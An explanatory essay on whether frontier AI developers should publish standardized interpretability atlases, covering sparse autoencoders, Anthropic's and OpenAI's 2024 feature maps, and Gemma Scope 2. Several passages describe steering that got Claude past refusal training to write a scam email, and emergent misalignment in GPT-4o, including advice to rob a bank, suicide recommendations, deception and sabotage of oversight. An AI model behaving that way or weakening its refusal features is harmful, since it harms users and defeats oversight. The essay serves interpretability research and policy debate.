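# Should frontier AI developers publish standardized interpretability atlases of their models?

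## What an interpretability atlas is and what it means to publish one

An interpretability atlas is a browsable catalogue of the parts found inside an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Each entry briefly describes what a part responds to, gives examples of text that activate it, and reports measurements of its effect on the model's output. Researchers use these catalogues to study why a model behaves as it does, which is seldom clear from its answers alone. Neuronpedia, an open-source website, hosts many of these atlases, and visitors could search about 50 million entries there in November 2026.

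The models on that site, such as Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models among the most capable in the world, mostly keep their strongest models closed. Whether they should publish atlases of those models too, in a common form that allows comparison, is an open policy question.

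The idea of an interpretability atlas predates today's chatbots. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* described a map of an image-recognition network. The map was made by running a million images through the network, placing similar internal states near each other on a flat grid, and drawing a picture for each cell of what the network responded to there. In 2020 OpenAI's *Microscope* catalogued every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models. Researchers took a different approach with language models because they came to doubt that neurons were the right units to catalogue.

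### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A list of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, so we can speak of directions in activation space. A neuron is a single computing unit in the model that produces one number at a time.

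Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over a combination of neurons because it needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains this for general readers. On this view, an atlas should catalogue features, which are directions in activation space that each seem to stand for one concept. Cammarata, however, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the neurons of modern models are legible as they are.

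Features do not come with the model. Researchers find them by training a second, smaller network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on activations recorded from the first. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and give the standard equations. An encoder turns an activation x, with n numbers, into m feature strengths, where m is much larger than n:

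f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

A decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the full set of features for one place in the model is a dictionary. Training pursues two aims, a faithful reconstruction and few active features, by making this sum as small as possible:

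L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Reducing one term tends to increase the other, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the need to balance them as one reason large SAEs are hard to study.

### A worked example

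Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose a dictionary holds two features, d1 = (0.6, 0.8), which stands for bridges, and d2 = (1, 0), which stands for San Francisco. While processing a sentence about the Golden Gate, the model computes the activation x = (2.2, 1.6). The decoder can rebuild it exactly:

2·d1 + 1·d2 = (1.2, 1.6) + (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6)

So the bridge feature is active at strength 2 and the San Francisco feature at strength 1. An encoder that has learned the right weights computes these strengths directly from x. It multiplies the second number by 1.25 to get 2 for the bridge, and subtracts 0.75 times the second number from the first to get 1 for San Francisco.

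With d1 alone, the best copy would be 2.6·d1 = (1.56, 2.08), which leaves a squared error of 0.64. Some newer SAEs replace the second term of the sum with a fixed penalty for each active feature. If that penalty is above 0.64, the poorer copy gives a smaller sum than the exact one, and the record no longer includes San Francisco. The contents of an atlas therefore depend partly on a setting its makers chose.

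Steering means changing a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs. Adding 3·d1 = (1.8, 2.4) to the activation moves it to (4.0, 4.0), which equals 5·d1 + 1·d2. This raises the bridge feature from 2 to 5 and leaves the other at 1, and the model continues computing from the new point. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes a real case from the developer Anthropic. Researchers there held a "transit infrastructure" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet at five times its maximum strength and asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The model normally answered that it was best to walk, but with steering it said to walk across the bridge.

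### What an entry holds

An atlas entry for d1 might look like this (all the figures are invented):

| Field | Entry for d1 | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | toy-model@layer-1:1 | The model, the dictionary and the feature's number in it |
| Label | "bridges" | A short description of what the feature responds to |
| Top examples | "across the old suspension bridge" (7.9); "the viaduct above the valley" (7.1) | The passages on which the feature was most active, with its strength |
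| Firing frequency | 0.04% of tokens | How often the feature is active in a sample of text |
| Effect on output | Raises "span" and "river"; lowers "indoors" | Words that the feature makes more or less likely to come next |
| Quality score | 74 out of 100 | How well the label predicts when the feature is active |

The identifier's form and the score's scale follow *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to its entries. Another AI model usually writes the label, since people can examine only a small fraction of a large dictionary by hand. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) ran 1.7 million sentences through a small model, kept the 16 passages that most strongly activated each of 36,864 features, and had GPT-5 mini describe what the passages had in common. A common way to score a label is to give it to an AI model, have that model predict where the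 feature will fire in other text, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

Real entries are less tidy than the invented one. Feature 1566 in one Neuronpedia dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, is active on 0.053% of tokens and has four labels, each from a different AI model. One label refers to the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco. The other three describe the word "Golden" in the names of awards, achievements or sports teams. The feature makes words such as "retriever" and "rod" more likely, so the word "golden" is probably a better guess at what it represents than the bridge.

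### Four levels of release

A developer can publish selected findings, browsable labels and examples, the dictionary itself, or the model's weights as well.

When a developer publishes selected findings, outsiders can follow the argument and try the method on other models. Ronge and colleagues had no access to the internals of Claude 3 Sonnet, so they tested Anthropic's published claims on the open-weight Llama 3.1 8B. They could extract features and steer with them, but the steering was fragile, and its results shifted with the layer, the steering strength and the context. To apply that finding to Claude, they had to assume that different models develop similar features.

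If a developer publishes browsable labels and examples for a whole dictionary, an outsider can search for a topic such as deception, read the passages behind each label, and spot labels that do not fit them. But the outsider sees only passages selected by the developer's own procedure.

A researcher who has the dictionary itself can measure the angles between its features, find near-duplicates and compare it with other dictionaries. The encoder is still of little use to anyone who can't run the model, because it takes the model's activations as input.

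Once the weights are public too, outsiders can run their own text through the model, test every label, steer the model and train alternative dictionaries. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released such dictionaries for open-source models, along with a tool for viewing them.

Readers need to be able to run the model to test whether a label is accurate. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took features of Google's Gemma 3 27B that were active on the same sentence in English and Russian and whose labels described its content. He then checked whether they were also active on English rewordings and on the Serbian version. In the deepest layer tested, the features missed 7.3% of the English rewordings and 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, though Karne did not examine whether a broader feature was active instead. The labels mostly fit their own top examples, so a reader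 with only the catalogue would not have noticed the problem. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labelled as web development instructions. Text written to match that label did not activate the feature at all, but material about the programming language Dart did.

A developer could also keep the weights private, run the model on text that outsiders submit, and return the feature strengths. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes such a limited view of internals as grey-box access, between black-box access (outputs only) and white-box access (everything). But the owner of a hosted service can close it. The company Goodfire offered a feature browser and steering interface for Llama 3, described in its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, and had retired both by February 2026.

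### Five things to standardize

A standard format for atlases could specify which unit to map, what to measure, how to name the units, how to record versions and how to score quality. Agreement on one of these would not settle the others.

The most basic choice in making an atlas is which unit of the model to catalogue. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists 8.6 million neurons and more than 36,000 attention heads, which carry information between tokens, alongside its SAE features. If one company catalogued neurons and another catalogued features, their atlases would have no type of entry in common.

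Even with the same unit, measurements are comparable only if they come from comparable samples of text. Neuronpedia's figures for the Gemma 2 2B feature above come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens. An entry for the larger Gemma 2 27B used 24,576 passages, or about 3.1 million tokens. Small samples most affect measurements of rare features. One Neuronpedia entry, labelled as documentation links and related topics, has a firing frequency of 0.006%. At that rate, a feature would fire only about 190 times in the smaller sample.

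Labels are harder to standardize, as the four given to feature 1566 suggest. A standard could prescribe the labelling model and its instructions, or a shared vocabulary, but neither would ensure that a label is accurate. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats labels as brief aids to the reader and identifies a feature by its model, its SAE and its index number. Those three identifiers are the core of a version record. Feature 1566 in another SAE is unrelated, and if a developer trains the model further, its activations change and the old entries may no longer be accurate.

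*DECODE* (2026) points out that no true explanation of an SAE feature exists to check a label against, and that different quality scores can rate the same label differently. Scores for whole dictionaries also diverge. He and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the activations their SAEs reproduced, and how well the model performed when it ran on the rebuilt activations. Allowing more features to be active at once barely changed the first measure but generally improved the second. A developer that chooses its own score could therefore choose the one that makes its results look better.

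### The case for and against publication

One reason to publish an atlas is to allow outside checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators' access to frontier systems depends on the developer's discretion, and that access to internals is highly limited. Any researcher could examine a published atlas without asking permission. Publication would also save other researchers from having to repeat the work. To make Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters. Few universities could do the same, and none has to once the result is public. A third reason is accountability. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's investigations of misbehaviour by its models, including attacks on real computer systems,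 often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. If a company explains an incident by pointing to features inside its model, a public atlas would let others look those features up.

One argument against publishing atlases is that the methods are immature. Lindsey also reports that over the past year Anthropic's team has shifted its focus from breaking models down into components to work with a more immediate effect on safety. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A standard written now could tie developers to a unit of analysis that researchers later abandon, and developers would have to pay for a new atlas with every new model. Atlases could also be misused. Qwen3 models refused requests when He and colleagues strengthened selected features, and someone able to run a model could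 try weakening such features to get harmful requests answered. Finally, an atlas may give away trade secrets. Competition has made companies more restrictive about their data and model designs, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), and an atlas may reveal some of this information. Hussein and colleagues mapped 16,384 features of a Gemma model and found that many concerned programming and code, which they thought probably reflected what Google had trained the model on.

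## Claude and GPT-4: partial maps of closed models

In May and June 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a partial map of a model whose weights they kept private. Newer models have since replaced both, so the maps now matter mainly as precedents. They show roughly how much frontier developers have been willing to publish about a closed model, and how much of it outsiders could check.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

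Before *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), researchers had trained sparse autoencoders mostly on small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a large commercial one. The team tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They trained three autoencoders on activations from a single layer halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

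| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

About 12 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were usable. The rest were dead, meaning they did not fire once in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

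Templeton and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in the activations each dictionary explained. The usual formula is:

share explained = 1 − (sum of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (sum of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and x̄ is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. All three dictionaries scored at least 0.65, so they failed to capture up to 35% of the variation.

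Whole concepts were missing too. Claude could list every London borough and name individual streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Rare concepts were the most likely to be absent. In a dictionary with N live features, a concept had roughly an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared about once in every N tokens of text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features to have an even chance. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. However, a dictionary can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own, because features can combine. A feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State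 would together identify New York City.

Templeton and colleagues chose the first features they presented, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, because they were easy to interpret. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones matched less well. The researchers said these features were not representative, and they also tested 100 features and 100 neurons drawn at random. Claude 3 Opus labelled both sets, and its labels predicted activations significantly better, on average, for features than for neurons.

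The bridge feature became famous through steering, in which Templeton and colleagues fixed it at a chosen strength and left the rest of each activation unchanged, including whatever the dictionary had failed to capture. At ten times its highest recorded strength, the feature made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic put a steered version online for 24 hours. One example in Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* is its recommendation to spend $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In a piece also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that its first suggested name for a pet pelican was "Golden Gate".

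For a day, anyone could test one feature of a closed model with their own questions. But the test revealed little about the quality of the whole map, because steering with one feature can work just as well when the other entries are wrong.

The dictionaries also contained features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but when Templeton and colleagues set a scam-email feature to ten times its maximum observed activation, it wrote one requesting $1,000,000. They warned against reading too much into the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

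### GPT-4

About two weeks later, OpenAI published its own map. Gao and colleagues had trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Their encoder keeps only the k strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero. This removes the need for a penalty on feature strengths, so training can focus mainly on reconstructing the activations accurately. They also changed the starting weights and added a term to the training loss to reactivate dead features. By the same 10-million-token test, only 7% of the features were dead. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice as large.

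To find out how much of GPT-4's behaviour the dictionary captured, Gao and colleagues replaced the model's real activations with the rebuilt ones. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Performance improves slowly as compute grows, so this does not mean that the model lost 90% of its abilities. Still, a developer that had spent ten times as much on training to make up the difference would consider it large.

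The same dictionary looked nearly perfect on another common score, which compares the rebuilt activations with deleting the activations altogether:

fraction recovered = (L_deleted − L_rebuilt) / (L_deleted − L_original)

Deleting the activations raises the model's error in predicting text (L), and the fraction recovered is the share of that increase that the rebuilt activations remove. GPT-4's dictionary scored 98.2%. Gao and colleagues put this figure in a footnote because deletion raises the error so much that even a poor dictionary scores well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error is 2.00 normally, 12.00 after deletion and 2.18 with the rebuilt activations. The fraction recovered is then 9.82/10, or 98.2%, but the rise from 2.00 to 2.18 could undo a large part of the training.

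OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that many of the features were hard to interpret and that the company had no good way to check its interpretations. It estimated that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. OpenAI also trained the dictionary on passages of only 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues thought might be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

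### What was released and what was withheld

| Release level | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected findings | Released: studies of chosen features, steering tests, known gaps | Released: training method, quality scores, highlighted features |
| Browsable labels and examples | Released: a feature browser | Released: a feature viewer |
| The dictionary itself | Not released | Not released; OpenAI released dictionaries for the older GPT-2 small |
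| The model's weights | Not released | Not released |

Even the second level had gaps. The example passages in Anthropic's browser came from public collections of web text and other documents, while Anthropic's training data stayed private. None came from the conversations used to turn Claude into an assistant, so they may poorly illustrate features that matter in conversation. Templeton and colleagues also looked for the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" when a user asked how to make methamphetamine. They found a general feature for harm, active on text about drugs, violence and abuse, but did not link to its examples because the content was unpleasant. That is understandable, but a reader interested in how Claude refuses dangerous requests would want to see this feature more than most others.

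Willison notes in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that OpenAI's viewer let visitors explore features of GPT-4 and highlighted some interesting ones on its homepage. People could run new text only through the dictionaries for GPT-2 small.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Both companies kept publishing research on closed models after 2024, usually about a particular problem. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, following earlier steering tests that the company described as qualitative. The most detailed example is OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

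In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied what changes inside a model when this happens. They trained versions of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 correct or incorrect answers in areas such as health, law and coding. They then asked each version 44 questions and had another model judge how many of the answers were malicious, illegal or unethical.

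To look for a cause, the researchers started with a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared each feature's average strength on the 44 questions before and after the bad training, and kept 1,000 that had risen strongly. They then steered the original model with each feature in turn, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of its answers became incoherent. Ten features stood out because they produced bad behaviour in the original model when strengthened and reduced it in the badly trained versions when weakened.

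The feature with the largest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several other features concerned sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them. These characters also behave badly in other ways, so the misbehaviour spreads. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that weakening the feature almost completely suppressed misbehaviour in the version trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

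Wang and colleagues also tested whether the feature could serve as an early warning. They kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misbehaviour appeared in their evaluation at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became substantially more active at 5%, when the misbehaviour score was still zero.

Results like this make an atlas attractive, because the ordinary test of the model's answers had found nothing. But the researchers' task was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out, and the extra training was short and narrow, so the relevant features were likely to stand out. A model they trained to cheat on coding tasks provides stronger evidence. It scored zero on the main evaluation, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and it showed more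 deception and sabotage of oversight in other tests.

OpenAI has continued this line of work. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) worked on tracing bad answers to individual features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* is about features that counteract this misalignment.

### What outsiders could check

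Outsiders could test the methods on open-weight models. OpenAI itself pointed researchers interested in emergent misalignment to a set of these models, and several groups have looked for persona features in such models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of features before and after bad training in four open-weight models. The training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and personas people use to get around safeguards, and weakened features tied to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with single features produced bad answers up to 62% of the time in well-behaved models and brought badly trained ones almost back to normal.

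Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents from a public collection of training text for the likely origin of the features, a step that readers outside OpenAI could not have taken with GPT-4o. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, which fits the explanation that Wang and colleagues had offered.

*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* also reports a partial replication. Neuronpedia lists the project under Andy Arditi's name and hosts dictionaries from it. One has 131,072 features for a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and comes with loading instructions, so a sceptical reader can download the dictionary and the model and repeat the tests.

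None of this work verifies the figures for the closed models. Finding persona features in four other models makes it more likely that GPT-4o has them, but does not establish that its toxic persona feature responds to 5% bad data. Outsiders also cannot recalculate the 65% of variance explained for Claude or the 10% of compute for GPT-4, because both calculations require the model's activations. Labels are hard to check without running the model, and even a high score does not show that a label is accurate. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A common scoring method still gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop".

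### Does a selection count as transparency?

The findings that the two companies chose to publish are clearly worth having, and some made their maps or models look bad. Anthropic reported the dead features and missing boroughs in Claude's dictionaries, and OpenAI reported the performance lost in GPT-4's. Wang and colleagues disclosed that an internal version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, sometimes recommended suicide to users unprompted. The replications on open-weight models were possible only because OpenAI had explained its method in detail.

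Outsiders cannot tell what the selection leaves out. A reader who searches a developer's browser for a feature about deceiving auditors may find none for any of three reasons: the model has no such feature, the dictionary missed it (as Claude's largest dictionary missed about 40% of the London boroughs), or the developer removed the entry. The reader would see the same empty page in each case. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI removed entries to hide a problem, but a standard also has to work for less trustworthy developers.

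Selection also happens without any wish to mislead. In their search for persona features, Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million candidates to 1,000 and then to ten. Each step made sense for their question, but they ranked the features by their response to questions about one kind of misbehaviour, so they could easily have missed a feature behind a different kind. As a partial remedy, they tried ranking the features by their response to the training data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100. The researchers did not know whether a similar approach would work for deciding which features actually cause misbehaviour.

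Readers could correct for some of this if they had a browser that covered every feature and could sample features at random. If 3% of the labels were badly wrong, a reader who could recognize the errors would find at least one in a random sample of 100 about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Random sampling is a good check on average quality, but it is very unlikely to find a single dangerous feature among millions. To help readers find such features, a standard could fix the questions and the ranking method before a model is trained, and require developers to publish the top 1,000 features, whatever they are. Readers would still have to trust that the developer had run the procedure honestly.

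### Reasons for withholding a full dictionary

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published a complete dictionary for a closed flagship model. Anthropic's 2024 map covered one layer of a medium-sized model, and OpenAI's covered one layer of GPT-4.

The companies have said little about why they withheld the dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues describe Claude 3 Sonnet as proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They cite this to explain choices such as not reporting the model's size, leaving the units off certain charts and using a simplified way of splitting text into tokens, but they do not discuss the dictionary separately. OpenAI listed what it was sharing and gave no reason for leaving out the GPT-4 dictionary.

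Anthropic's competitive reason is easy to infer. A feature's direction is a list with as many numbers as the activation, so anyone who downloaded the dictionary could count them and learn the model's width, which is a strong clue to the size that Anthropic had chosen not to report. A developer could hide the width by publishing only the angles between features, at least for a modest sample, but outsiders could then no longer use the dictionary to steer or analyse activations.

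Anthropic's own experiments give the safety reason some support, since steering with the scam-email feature got past Claude's training to refuse. But steering required access to the model while it was running, so someone with only the dictionary could not have repeated the result on Claude. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether the weights leak or the developer offers steering as a service.

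Anthropic may also have become less likely to publish a full dictionary of a current Claude model simply because it is making fewer dictionaries. Lindsey describes the team's priorities as moving away from breaking models down into components.

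## Gemma Scope 2: a full release for an open-weight model

Most of the reasons for withholding a dictionary are weaker when the model itself is public. In December 2025, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, a set of dictionaries for every layer of every model in the Gemma 3 family, whose weights it had already released. Anyone can download the dictionaries too. The release is detailed enough to serve as a draft specification for an atlas, and it gives some idea of the resources needed to make one.

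### What the release contains

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version, which only continues text, and a chat version, which Google trained further to follow instructions. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP.

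Each site has four standard dictionaries, one for each combination of two widths (about 16,000 or 262,000 features) and two settings for how many features are active at once. Four depths in each model have more settings, including residual-stream dictionaries with a million features. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so the standard set alone comes to 744 dictionaries and about 104 million features for each version of that model, though many of the features must be near-duplicates. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone reuse and adapt the files if they give credit.

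The first Gemma Scope, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, built for the older Gemma 2 models, was narrower.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models mapped at every layer | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Coverage of the 27B model | Three layers | All layers |
| Chat versions | Three layers of the 9B model | Every dictionary has a chat counterpart |
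| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Dictionaries spanning several layers | None | Four-layer crosscoders for every model; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
| Data stored | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |

Labels are much scarcer than dictionaries. When Karne tested labels for Gemma 3 27B in 2026, Neuronpedia had them for four of the model's 62 layers. Anthropic did the reverse for Claude 3 Sonnet, publishing a feature browser but not the dictionary. Either release could satisfy a standard that required only "an atlas."

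### Choosing how many features are active

The dictionaries use an activation function called JumpReLU. For each feature, the encoder computes a provisional strength z, and the function keeps z only if it exceeds a threshold θ that training has set for that feature:

JumpReLU(z) = z · H(z − θ)

H equals 1 when its input is positive and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, a strength of 0.3 becomes 0 and a strength of 2.0 stays at 2.0. The older method penalizes the sum of the strengths, so it also lowers the strengths of features that should be active. With JumpReLU, training can adjust whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.

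Lieberum and colleagues paired this function with a fixed penalty λ for each active feature. To get dictionaries of different sparsity they varied λ and measured how many features were active as a result. For the second release, McDougall and colleagues set a target number K and penalized departures from it:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (2/K) · (‖f(x)‖₀ − K)²

Here ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active features. If the target is 50, the penalty is 4λ when either 40 or 60 features are active. This makes it easier to train dictionaries for different layers or models to about the same sparsity, which matters because a dictionary with more active features will usually reconstruct activations better.

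There is a small discrepancy between the published formula and its description. McDougall and colleagues say that the factor 2/K gives the penalty about the same slope as the older one when twice the target number of features are active. As printed, the slope at that point is four times as large (4λ instead of λ). Either the formula or the description is wrong, and anyone trying to reproduce the dictionaries would need to know which.

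A second penalty targets features that fire too often. Using an aggressive version of it, the team eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. This probably makes the catalogue easier to read. But because the team chose to penalize very common features, their absence from the catalogue does not show that the model has none.

### Transcoders, crosscoders and the cost of mapping layers together

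A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point. A transcoder describes what an MLP does: it takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict its output y(x) from a few active features, by minimizing

‖y(x) − (W_dec f(x) + b_dec)‖²

Some of the released transcoders add a term, W_skip x, that computes the linear part of the calculation, so the features only have to account for the rest. Transcoders are useful for tracing how one feature influences another. If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connections between transcoder features become linear, and they can calculate each earlier feature's contribution to a later one with multiplication and addition.

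Models can also spread one feature over several layers, and separate dictionaries for each layer then record only fragments of it. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers. In Gemma Scope 2, each crosscoder feature reads from one layer and helps rebuild the activations of that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLPs, predicting all their outputs together.

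A cross-layer transcoder grows quickly with the number of layers because each feature needs a separate set of decoder weights for every layer it writes to. In a 62-layer model, separate transcoders for each layer need 62 decoders. A cross-layer transcoder with the same number of features per layer needs a decoder from each layer to itself and to every later layer, or 62 × 63 / 2 = 1,953 in total. Doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of decoders. A four-layer crosscoder needs only ten, which helps explain why every Gemma 3 model has crosscoders while only the two smallest have cross-layer transcoders.

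McDougall and colleagues saved training time by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. They left out features in later layers that closely matched features chosen from earlier layers. Code that skips inactive features can also reduce the arithmetic, though the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final release used such code.

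Cross-layer transcoders take more resources than single-layer ones, but in Gemma 3 1B they generally let the team explain a given share of the influence on a prediction with fewer features. However, the models that take the fewest resources to map this way are the least like a frontier model.

### What an atlas costs to make

Open Source For You's *Google DeepMind Open Sources Gemma Scope 2* quotes the developer's figures, which put storage for the second release at 110 petabytes, roughly five times the total for the first. The dictionaries have over 1 trillion parameters in total, up from hundreds of billions in the first release.

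Most of the 2024 storage held activations. Lieberum and colleagues report that the activations for 8 billion tokens, at one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, took about 100 tebibytes, or about 14 kilobytes per token. They kept the activations on disk to train many dictionaries on the same data. By their calculations, storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once with the model. A developer can delete the activations after training, and users download only the dictionaries, so the 110 petabytes are needed mainly while the dictionaries are being made.

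The amount of compute used is harder to establish. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) puts the first release at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding one compute-intensive step in that model's training, and at over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which proposes a way to build dictionaries with less compute, notes that the 2024 paper doesn't report the training time or how often the team ran Gemma to collect activations.

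If an atlas of a flagship model also took around 15% of the compute used to train the model, few developers would make one voluntarily. They could use far less compute by mapping only a few layers or training fewer variants. Much of the compute in both releases went into giving researchers a choice of widths and sparsities, and a disclosure rule would not need to require all of them.

Outsiders can train small dictionaries themselves. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trained one on about 100 million tokens from a one-billion-parameter Llama model in 7.91 hours on a single GPU. The narrowest dictionaries in the 2024 Gemma Scope each used 4 billion tokens, which would take about 13 days at the same speed. Gemma 3 27B would need 186 such runs to have one dictionary per site and layer, and each would be far slower because the model is much larger.

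### Choices that bear on a standard

McDougall and colleagues released extra dictionaries, trained from different random seeds, for one combination of width and sparsity at the selected depths. Outsiders can therefore compare these dictionaries to see whether a feature appears under other seeds. Retraining one configuration takes little compute compared with training the whole suite, so a standard could reasonably require it.

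The chat dictionaries also let researchers compare individual features before and after training on conversations. The team started each one from the finished base dictionary and continued training it, using prompts from two public collections and responses generated by the Gemma models. Feature 500 in the chat dictionary therefore began as feature 500 in the base dictionary. If the team had trained the two from scratch, researchers would first have had to match their features.

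With this method, a dictionary that starts from the base model may be slow to represent concepts the model learned only in chat training. The 2024 results suggest that this drawback is modest. Dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raised the chat version's prediction error only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat version itself, though they were worse at reconstructing its activations. Lieberum and colleagues speculated that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on next-word prediction. Some of those new features might be important for safety research.

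The team also ran common evaluations on its dictionaries, using 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each (about 2.1 million tokens) and excluding the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a passage. One measure was the increase in the model's prediction error when it ran on rebuilt activations. Another was the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus the fraction explained, the measure Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude. To test labels, the team used a simple form of the usual prediction test, in which a model received a feature's label and a shuffled set of passages and had to pick out the ones that activated the feature. Rarer features tended to score somewhat better.

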